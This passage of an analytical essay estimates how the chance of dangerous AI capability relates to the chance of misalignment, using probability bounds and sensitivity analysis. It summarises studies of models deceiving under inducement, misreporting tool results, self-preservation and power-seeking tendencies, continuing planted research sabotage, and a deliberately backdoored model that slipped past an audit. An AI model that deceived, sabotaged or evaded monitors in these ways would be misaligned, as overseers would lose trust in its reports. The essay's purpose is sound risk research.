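| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
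| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable models behaved better on both tests. At Google, Meta and Mistral they behaved worse on both, and at Alibaba the result depended on the test. Any one row is weak evidence, because four models ranked at random would produce a perfect reverse ranking like Mistral's 1 time in 24.

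The differences between companies are probably more reliable than the correlations within them. Three models with nearly the same capability score, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, behaved safely in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between companies explained about half of the remaining variation in safety rankings, or about a third after correcting for the small number of models. This fits the idea that a developer's choices are a common cause of capability and misalignment. Perhaps only some companies give their best models the most thorough safety training, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

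Small samples have already misled researchers in this area. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Azarm and colleagues also ran their power-seeking tests on seven models, so a correlation between their results and capability would be just as unreliable.

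### A score that multiplies motive by capability

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* appears to support product models directly. The researchers scored 13 AI models from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to keep going despite monitoring. The product of the three scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant that the model carried out a harmful action and the monitor missed it.

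This correlation is between a prediction and an outcome. It does not show whether motive and capability rise together, since it could occur whether their dependence is positive, negative or absent. It also does not show that multiplying is the right way to combine the factors. The combined scores run only from 0.06 to 0.17, and over such a narrow range adding the factors might well rank the models similarly.

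Multiplying averages also hides the kind of dependence that matters when inputs are uncertain. A model could have moderate motive and capability on average, but have its worst motives in the situations where it is most capable. The product of the averages would then be too low. The researchers partly addressed this by matching the scores to individual scenarios, using only the motive and abilities that each scenario involved. The correlation across all pairs of models and scenarios then fell to 0.57. Some of that drop is noise, since each failure rate is based on only 20 cases. The researchers acknowledge that multiplication leaves finer interactions between the factors unresolved.

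The score also counts capability more than once, because the monitoring factor includes skills such as noticing oversight and persuading others. A more capable model would have these skills even if its goals did not lead it to misuse them.

The ranking does not follow capability alone, and among the strongest models, capability is a poor predictor of rank on the combined score. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which the researchers attribute mainly to the monitoring factor.

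### Comparisons within one model

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. Changing part of a single model and keeping the rest fixed removes most of those differences.

Three of the Qwen models can run with or without extended reasoning. Turning extended reasoning on raised their misaligned-motive scores by 18% to 33%, or up to about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also generally raised their capability, especially their ability to act autonomously. Company, model size and pretraining data cannot explain these increases, because they are the same in both modes. Capability and measured misaligned motive are therefore positively dependent for these three models.

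It is less clear whether the models' goals got worse. The motive score averages five tendencies: curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over humans, and sycophancy. One of the curiosity tests counts how often a model asks a clarifying question about an ambiguous request. Most users would call that good behaviour, and reasoning could easily encourage it, so a higher score may not mean worse goals. This objection is weaker for the tendency to favour AI, which showed the strongest effect.

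Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favoured. Later versions sided more with the grader.

This is closer to M than most benchmark results, because it concerns what a model is trying to achieve when its reward differs from what its developers want. The comparison also avoids differences between companies. But more training both makes a model more capable and gives it more practice at earning reward. If the practice causes the trend, a developer who reached the same capability with less of this kind of training, or with safety training alongside it, might not see the same trend.

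An experiment in the opposite direction shows that capability and misbehaviour are only loosely linked. In the study that produced the combined score, fine-tuning one Qwen model on about 3,000 examples aimed at its three worst motives cut its failure rate in the simulations from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general ability tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Developers can therefore reduce misbehaviour with little loss of capability, at least in tests. The fine-tuning may have changed the model's goals or only its behaviour in situations like these, and the failure rate cannot distinguish the two.

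### Deception in different kinds of task

The association between capability and misbehaviour can change sign with the task, even when the models and the definition of misbehaviour stay the same. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added an inducement to deceive, such as a penalty for failure, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting goal. The study counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented facts available to the model, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after the tool reported that the file did not exist.

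They then compared the deception rates with scores on the most similar capability benchmark for each kind of task. When models used tools and reported the results, the stronger ones generally deceived less under inducement. In coding, stronger models deceived slightly more. In long, multi-step tasks, most models deceived so often that the rates could hardly vary with capability.

The lighter and heavier models from two companies illustrate the pattern and its exceptions:

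| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (lighter) | 67% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 (heavier) | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (lighter) | 78% | 44% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (heavier) | 81% | 22% | 99% |

*Deception rates with an inducement.*

On coding tasks, Anthropic's larger Claude model deceived more than twice as often as its smaller one, while DeepSeek's larger model deceived half as often as its smaller one. The two Claude models also come from different generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

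The measured rate of deception depends as much on the test conditions as on the task. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of long tasks without an inducement and in nearly all of them with one. A forecaster estimating whether capable systems are misaligned has to decide which condition is more like the one those systems will face. If M is a disposition, a model that deceives only when given an inducement already has it, and the low rate without one is reassuring only if inducements will be rare.

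Lying about a download is also very different from having goals that could lead to catastrophe. This kind of deception could come from a narrow habit of making tasks look finished. The deception is relevant to M mainly because developers rely on honest reports to find more serious problems.

### Better alignment and higher risk

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily internally and offered to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for the model describes "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The company considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Yet it rated the overall risk, though very low, as higher than for previous models.

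Anthropic explains this by comparing a careful, experienced mountaineering guide with a careless novice. Clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places, so they can be in greater danger despite the guide's caution. Similarly, Anthropic's staff trusted Mythos Preview with more access and checked on it less often. On the rare occasions when it misbehaved, its skill at software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at getting around restrictions.

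Some invented numbers show how this can work:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Tasks with a misaligned action | 1% | 0.4% |
| Such actions that do serious harm | 5% | 10% |
| Expected serious incidents | 0.5 | 2 |

The newer model misbehaves less than half as often per task, but the expected number of serious incidents is four times as high.

The same thing can happen to the joint probability of C and M. Suppose progress raises the probability of dangerous capability from 0.65 to 0.95, while better alignment methods lower P(M given C) from 0.40 to 0.30. The joint probability then rises from 0.26 to 0.285. Evidence that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable is therefore not enough to show that the joint probability is falling.

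The comparison between one model and its predecessor is also weak evidence of negative dependence between capability and misalignment. Anthropic improved its alignment training, its monitoring and its models' capabilities over the same period, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of effort and time. The positive correlations between capability and safety among Anthropic's models in the 40-model study also suggest negative dependence, but they come from the same company and probably reflect the same effort.

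Mythos Preview also had mixed results. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic says all the severe incidents it observed came before some of its most effective training changes. In a business simulation with instructions to maximise profit, an early version was also much more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. An outside group had an early version continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Both set-ups were artificial, but they show that "best-aligned" summarises many tests with differing results.

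Anthropic expects that a much more capable model with the same observed tendencies would carry more risk, and concludes that work on reducing risk has to speed up as capabilities grow. This comparison holds alignment constant and leaves open whether alignment would change with capability.

### Which models researchers can test

Most of these studies use models that a company decided to make available. If that decision depends on both capability and alignment, the available models can show a correlation that does not exist among all the models that companies train.

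OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Later comparisons of public models will leave it out, although it was presumably among the most capable models of its time.

Suppose that companies train 100 models, and that capability and misalignment are independent among them. Companies then hold back three quarters of the models that are both capable and misaligned, because those seem the most dangerous:

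| | Trained | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Capable and misaligned | 20 | 5 |
| Capable and aligned | 30 | 30 |
| Weak and misaligned | 20 | 20 |
| Weak and aligned | 30 | 30 |

Among all the trained models, 40% of the capable ones and 40% of the weak ones are misaligned. Among those on the market, the figures are 14% and 40%. The odds ratio has fallen from 1 to 1/4, so capable models look much safer than weak ones only because companies withheld misaligned capable models. If the true odds ratio had been 4, the same policy would have reduced it to 1 and hidden the relationship between capability and misalignment.

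Selection can also work the other way, because a company has little reason to sell a model that is both weak and badly behaved. If companies instead dropped three quarters of those models and released all the rest, the odds ratio would rise from 1 to 4, and capability would seem to make misalignment more likely. Both kinds of selection probably occur, and outsiders rarely learn how many models a company has discarded or why.

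Companies can also hold models back for reasons unrelated to alignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses an unreleased "Model 2" from Anthropic's August 2026 report, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised for general release, or too capable or dangerous. If a company withholds its most capable models regardless of their alignment, the released models cover a narrower range of capability, which usually weakens a correlation without reversing it.

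Højmark and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing versions of a model from a single training run, most of which OpenAI would never have offered to customers. More studies of this kind would help, but they require a company's cooperation, and a company might prefer to give researchers access to the runs that went well.

### What the tests measure

A measured correlation between capability and misalignment can be no more reliable than the misalignment score it uses. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in the same order, but those meant to measure the same safety concept often did not. Some pairs of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias had correlations near or below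 zero.

The format of two benchmarks (multiple-choice questions, exact answers or a language model as judge) often predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same concept. Desai and colleagues do not take weak agreement as proof that the tests are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Either way, a researcher who picks a different safety benchmark could easily get a different sign for the relationship between capability and safety.

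Some safety scores partly measure capability, which can bias their correlation with capability in either direction. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say. The correct response is that the question cannot be answered. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so more capable models will tend to look less biased.

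AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks, gives a safe score to a model that tries to do harm and fails. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama 3.1 8B had the safest score but the second-lowest score on GPQA, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. Scoring failed attempts as safe is sensible for predicting harm today but wrong for measuring M, which is about what a system would do if it were capable enough.

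Noise alone can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between the benchmarks they compared. If two benchmarks with that correlation were equally good measures of one underlying disposition, with unrelated errors, each would correlate with the disposition at about 0.47. A true correlation of 0.50 between the disposition and capability would then appear as 0.23. This calculation probably overstates the noise, because the benchmarks are meant to measure different things, but a weak observed correlation is still compatible with a stronger true one.

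Capable models may also recognise that they are in a test. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If the weaker one recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9% and 4%, even though the two are equally misaligned.

Assessments disagree on how well current models recognise tests. Uuk and colleagues, reviewing systems up to mid-2025, judged the evidence to be weakly against situational awareness, and the methodologically strongest study found evidence against it. Two other studies found signs of it but could not rule out that the models had memorised facts about themselves instead of working out their situation. Later models tested under the framework that multiplies motive by capability were generally good at recognising their circumstances. The newer systems may be better at this,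 but the two assessments also used different tests.

Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test changes Mythos Preview's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals that the company associates with such recognition. Cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reveal a model that behaves well only in tests. The company also relies on records of real use by its own staff. A model has no reason to treat this use as a test, but the records contain fewer extreme situations.

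An audit can miss misalignment even when the model does not recognise the audit as a test. In the latest of four exercises, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The standard alignment audit did not detect this behaviour, though separate monitoring did. A model whose misbehaviour had such rare triggers would get a good alignment score however capable it was.

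When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in their deception experiments from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, and it refused more often. Many of its responses included safety warnings, which suggests that the heavier pressure made the request look suspicious. More dramatic scenarios meant to provoke misbehaviour may therefore produce less of it in models that are good at recognising suspicious requests.

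### From today's models to a credence

A forecaster who uses these measurements to estimate x has to assume that the relationship will continue at much higher levels of capability. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence at current levels of capability does not limit what might happen at higher ones. Their overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", is a rating of the evidence, not a probability.

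Better experiments can only partly solve this. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run tests realistic enough for the results to apply to deployment. A convincing test of whether a system would take control, for example, would have to give it a real chance to do so.

Even with perfect tests, a second difficulty would remain, because all existing models come from one history, with one pace of progress, one set of laws and one race between companies. In terms of the law of total covariance, comparing these models can at best help estimate the covariance within our own kind of world. It cannot show whether futures with faster progress also have worse alignment. Comparing older models with newer ones does not help much, since capability, alignment methods and regulation all change together over time.

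The measurements are still evidence against extreme views. Models with nearly equal capability ranged from 19% to 99% safe behaviour on the same test, so capability alone does not determine misalignment. The spread also counts against the idea that general capability automatically brings good behaviour. Both conclusions apply only to current systems and the behaviour the test covers, but anyone who expects a nearly perfect relationship in future systems should explain why it is absent now.

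For the size of the dependence, the data do much less. Suppose a forecaster ignored every problem above and used the correlation across all 40 models as the correlation between capability and misalignment across futures. After reversing its sign, because the original score measures safety, it is 0.16, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.54. The table converts these rank correlations into joint probabilities with a Gaussian copula:

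| Correlation of capability with misalignment | x for p = 0.65, q = 0.40 | Carlsmith's product | x for p = 0.05, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0.23 | 4.5% | 0.0001 |
| 0 (independence) | 0.26 | 5.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.54 | 0.34 | 6.7% | 0.0043 |

In the running example, Carlsmith's estimate falls to 4.5% at one end of the interval and rises to 6.7% at the other. For the pair of rare events, the estimates at the two ends differ by a factor of about 40, and the forecaster would still not know whether multiplying the marginals overestimates or underestimates the joint probability.

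## Sensitivity analysis with partial knowledge of the dependence

A forecaster who cannot measure the dependence between capability and misalignment may still be confident of its sign, or find its strongest forms implausible. Each such premise removes part of the Fréchet–Hoeffding range. The calculations below are illustrative and, unless stated otherwise, keep p = 0.65, q = 0.40 and Carlsmith's other four figures.

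| What the forecaster assumes | Joint probability x | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 to 0.40 | 1.0% to 7.9% |
| Positive dependence | 0.26 to 0.40 | 5.1% to 7.9% |
| Negative dependence | 0.05 to 0.26 | 1.0% to 5.1% |
| Odds ratio between 1/4 and 4 | 0.185 to 0.329 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Relative risk of misalignment between 1/2 and 2 | 0.193 to 0.315 | 3.8% to 6.2% |
| Positive dependence and an odds ratio of at most 4 | 0.26 to 0.329 | 5.1% to 6.5% |
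| Independence | 0.26 | 5.1% |

Knowing the sign of the dependence tightens only one of the two bounds on the joint probability. If the dependence is positive, the joint probability is at least 5.1%, but it could still be as high as 7.9%, so knowing this doesn't help a regulator who wants an upper limit on the risk. A limit on the strength of the dependence tightens both bounds.

In the relative risk row, if misalignment is k times as likely with dangerous capability as without it, then x = kpq/(kp + 1 − p), which gives 0.315 for k = 2. Unlike the odds ratio, the relative risk changes when the two events swap roles. If dangerous capability is instead between half and twice as likely with misalignment as without it, the probability of catastrophe is between 3.2% and 7.3%. The premise that neither event more than doubles the probability of the other combines two limits, so it is stronger than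 it sounds.

### Tipping points

The limits of 1/4 and 4 are assumptions. Tipping-point analysis avoids choosing limits in advance by starting from a conclusion and calculating how strong the dependence would have to be to change that conclusion.

The probability of catastrophe reaches 7% when x = 0.07 / 0.1976 = 0.354, where 0.1976 is the product of the other four figures. The odds ratio at that value of x is about 8.

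| Probability of catastrophe | P(M given C) | P(M given not C) | Odds ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.85 | about 1/32 |
| 3% | 0.23 | 0.71 | about 1/8 |
| 6% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| 7% | 0.55 | 0.13 | about 8 |
| 7.5% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 23 |
| 8% | – | – | impossible |

The conclusion that the risk is between 3% and 7% holds for any odds ratio between about 1/8 and 8, and the conclusion that it is below 8% requires no assumption about the dependence. A risk of 3% would mean that weak systems are three times as likely to be misaligned as dangerously capable ones, while a risk of 7% would mean that dangerous capability raises the chance of misalignment from 13% to 55%. The second seems easier to believe, but the main advantage of the method is that readers can judge for themselves.

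Ding and VanderWeele (2015) draw the same distinction for studies of cause and effect in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. They can calculate how strong a hidden factor must be to explain a result without making further assumptions, but to calculate how far the result could move, they must assume how strong the factor is.

### How much dependence a common cause can create

This kind of reasoning goes back to the dispute over smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that people's genes might both dispose them to smoke and cause lung cancer. A year later Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that any such factor would have to be very strong to explain the link.

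*Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reproduces Cornfield's argument. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because they tend to produce some "hormone X", then hormone X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. According to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), Cornfield and his colleagues then argued that nobody could suggest a candidate for such a factor and that one was very unlikely to be found later. On a page about Cornfield, Schield quotes the epidemiologist J. P. Vandenbroucke, who wrote that the derivation might be seen as the starting point of all sensitivity analyses.

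Cornfield and colleagues proved only half of the result often credited to them. Poole points out in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that their condition concerns the link between the hidden factor and smoking. Bross and Schlesselman later showed that the factor must also raise the risk of the disease at least ninefold.

Ding and VanderWeele combine the two links into one limit. Applied to C and M, it needs two numbers:

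- g is the largest factor by which any state of the common cause is more likely with dangerous capability than without it.
- h is the probability of misalignment in the state where it is highest, divided by its probability in the state where it is lowest.

If the common cause is the only thing connecting C and M, then

P(M given C) / P(M given not C) ≤ gh / (g + h − 1)

The limit comes from the strongest case, in which every future with dangerous capability is hurried and haste makes misalignment h times as likely. By the definition of g, a fraction 1/g of the other futures are then hurried. The probability of misalignment, relative to that in unhurried futures, is h with dangerous capability and h/g + (1 − 1/g) without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the limit.

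The limit is always lower than both g and h, so a common cause creates less dependence than either of its links might suggest:

| g and h at most | Largest relative risk | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 4.6% to 5.6% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.0% to 6.1% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.2% to 6.6% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.1% to 7.2% |

(For the lower ends, where the dependence is negative, g compares futures without dangerous capability to futures with it.)

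At the 7% tipping point, misalignment is 4.2 times as likely with dangerous capability as without it. For a common cause to produce this ratio alone, g and h must both exceed 4.2, and if they are equal, each must be at least 7.8. This equal-strength threshold is called the E-value, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes Ding and VanderWeele's result as its theoretical basis. By comparison, one early study of smoking and lung cancer found a relative risk of 10.73. For a hidden factor to produce that alone, g and h would each have to be at least about 21 if they were equal.

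Poole adds conditions on differences, which Cornfield and colleagues had dismissed as leading to "no useful conclusion". If a yes-or-no common cause is the only link, the gap between P(M given C) and P(M given not C) can't exceed either the gap in how common the cause is with and without C or the gap in P(M) that the cause produces. Poole thinks these conditions are probably more useful than ratios when outcomes are common, as C and M are here.

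At the 7% tipping point, the gap in misalignment is 41 percentage points. The earlier example of hurried progress falls just short of this because haste raised the probability of misalignment by only 40 points, though it was 55 points more common with dangerous capability than without it.

These limits can be too tight for two reasons. First, capability may also affect misalignment directly, for instance because capable systems are harder to supervise. If it doubles the probability of misalignment in every kind of world, the limit on the relative risk doubles too. With g and h at 2, the highest probability of catastrophe then rises from 5.6% to 6.6%. Second, there may be several common causes. Ding and VanderWeele's formula covers this case, but g and h then compare combinations of causes. Three causes that each double the chance of misalignment could together raise it eightfold, so a forecaster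 who finds no single strong common cause has not ruled out a strong combination.

### Three or more events

For two events, a range for the joint probability can be calculated from one premise about their dependence with simple arithmetic. Three events have eight combinations of outcomes, which makes it harder to see what a premise implies. Hailperin's linear programming method finds the range by treating each thing the forecaster claims to know as a constraint on the probabilities of those combinations.

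Suppose the third event is that safeguards fail, with a probability of 0.80. If the forecaster knows only the three marginals, the probability that all three events happen is between 0 and 0.40. If they also know that capability and misalignment occur together with probability 0.31, it is between 0.11 and 0.31. These two solutions reach the ends:

| Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Lowest | Highest |
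|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.20 |

In the first solution, safeguards hold only in futures where systems are both capable and misaligned. In the second, they hold only where systems are neither, so they never prevent anything. A reader can check this case by hand by treating "capable and misaligned" as a single event and applying the two-event bounds to that event and the failure of safeguards.

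Linear programming is more useful when the known pairs overlap. In the example of hurried progress, half of all futures were hurried. C had a probability of 0.90 in those futures and 0.40 in the others, and M had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20. The joint probability of 0.31 also relied on C and M being independent within each kind of future. Without that assumption, hurried futures contribute between 0.25 and 0.30 to x, and the others between 0 and 0.10. So x is between 0.25 and 0.40, and the probability of catastrophe is between 4.9% and 7.9%. Knowing how each event is related to haste rules out nearly all negative dependence between C and M, although the forecaster makes no direct assumption about how they are related.

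The example with competent developers is less informative. The same calculation gives a range of 0.05 to 0.30 for x, which lowers the upper end but leaves the lower end unchanged.

The method also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone gives each of three events a probability of 0.50 and says that any two of them occur together only 10% of the time. The figures for any one pair are consistent, but together they imply that the probability of at least one event is at least 1.2, so the programme has no solution. The main practical limit is the number of events, because each added event doubles the number of unknowns, and 20 events produce more than a million.

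### Asking for the conditional probability

A forecaster who can state P(M given C) accurately does not need bounds. Research on expert judgement has found mixed evidence on whether people can do this.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews how analysts ask experts about dependence. In an important experiment covered by the review, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) asked MBA students with some statistical training about the dependence between pairs of variables, such as height and weight or the prices of two stocks, and compared their answers with real data.

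| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Among the worst for coherence, fourth of six for accuracy |
| Joint probability | Least accurate, and often implied impossible correlations |
| Probability that two random cases are ordered the same way on both quantities | Reasonably accurate, rarely incoherent |
| Correlation, stated directly | More accurate and more coherent than other measures |
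| Seven-point verbal scale | Good accuracy and coherence |

Participants also rated conditional and joint probabilities as the hardest to judge. This is a problem for product models, which rely on these judgments. Werner and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen and can confuse the probability of A given B with that of B given A.

Other studies give mixed results. Some researchers consider direct judgements of correlation unreliable even when trained statisticians make them. In a 2013 experiment, 14 experts judged how air pollutants were related, and whether conditional probabilities or direct correlations ranked higher depended on how the researchers averaged the results. Werner and colleagues attribute the success of direct correlations mainly to participants' statistical knowledge. Researchers in many applied studies still ask for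 conditional probabilities, because models can use them directly, and experts in a series of nuclear safety studies became familiar with the format.

All these experiments also concern quantities that people can observe many times. An expert who has seen thousands of people has a basis for judging how height and weight are related. Nobody has observed many futures, so the rankings may not carry over to C and M.

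In a 1983 study, Moskowitz and Sarin found that experts gave incoherent conditional probabilities, but their judgements improved greatly when they had a table of joint probabilities to fill in. A two-by-two table of capability and misalignment can help forecasters in the same way. A forecaster who says p = 0.65, q = 0.40 and P(M given C) = 0.70 has put 0.455 in the "capable and misaligned" cell, which is more than the 0.40 total for the misaligned column. They have to change at least one of the three numbers, and seeing the table may help them decide which.

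The verbal scale, which runs from 1 (very strong negative relationship) to 7 (very strong positive relationship), is another check. Each step changes the rank correlation by one third. With a Gaussian copula, one step above "no relationship" gives x = 0.31 and a 6.1% probability of catastrophe, and two steps give 0.36 and 7.1%. A forecaster whose stated P(M given C) is very different from the value implied by their answer on the scale should reconsider at least one of the two answers.

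A conditional probability can be misleading when judging a policy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an intervention can reduce the overall risk but leave catastrophes that are harder to recover from on average, because it mainly prevents the milder ones. Similarly, if a policy lowered p from 0.65 to 0.45 and x from 0.26 to 0.23, P(M given C) would rise from 40% to 51%, even though the dangerous combination had become less likely.

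### Dependence or disagreement about q?

For the running example, modest uncertainty about how likely misalignment is matters about as much as fairly strong dependence:

| What varies | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| q from 0.30 to 0.50, independence | 3.9% to 6.4% |
| q = 0.40, odds ratio from 1/4 to 4 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Both | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Actual disagreement about q is wider than 20 percentage points. Among Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who answered the question about alignment difficulty, the middle seven answers run from 30% to 75%. Using these answers as values of q and assuming independence gives probabilities of catastrophe from 3.9% to 9.6%. This range is about twice as wide as the range for odds ratios between 1/4 and 4, but slightly narrower than the full bounds.

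The comparison is imperfect because these answers were conditional and may partly reflect disagreement about dependence. Even so, someone with limited time would probably improve an estimate like Carlsmith's more by working on the probability of misalignment than on the odds ratio.

For rare events, dependence matters much more. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, raising the odds ratio from 1/4 to 4 increases the joint probability by a factor of 13. Under independence, q would have to vary from about 0.0026 to 0.034 to have the same effect.

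### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Critics can fairly object that a range of 1.0% to 7.9% doesn't help anyone decide what to do, especially when hardly anyone believes in the dependence that either endpoint requires.

Many decisions don't need a narrow range. If a government would act on any risk above 0.5%, every value between 1.0% and 7.9% leads to the same decision. The same is true if it would act only on a risk above 10%. The dependence between C and M can change the decision only when the threshold lies between the bounds. The decision then depends on which side of the tipping point the odds ratio falls. With a threshold of 3%, for example, the government has to judge whether an odds ratio below 1/8 is credible.

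How the range will be used also affects which end matters and how narrow the range must be. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing risk thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while lower-bound or directional estimates may be enough to prioritise mitigations.

The objection is strongest for rare events, where modest premises don't narrow the range enough. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the product is 0.05%. An odds ratio of only 2.1 doubles it to 0.1%, and few people could rule out a dependence that weak. A decision that depends on whether the joint probability exceeds 0.1% should not rely on the product of the marginals. In that case the wide range accurately describes what the forecaster knows, and narrowing it would require evidence that nobody has.
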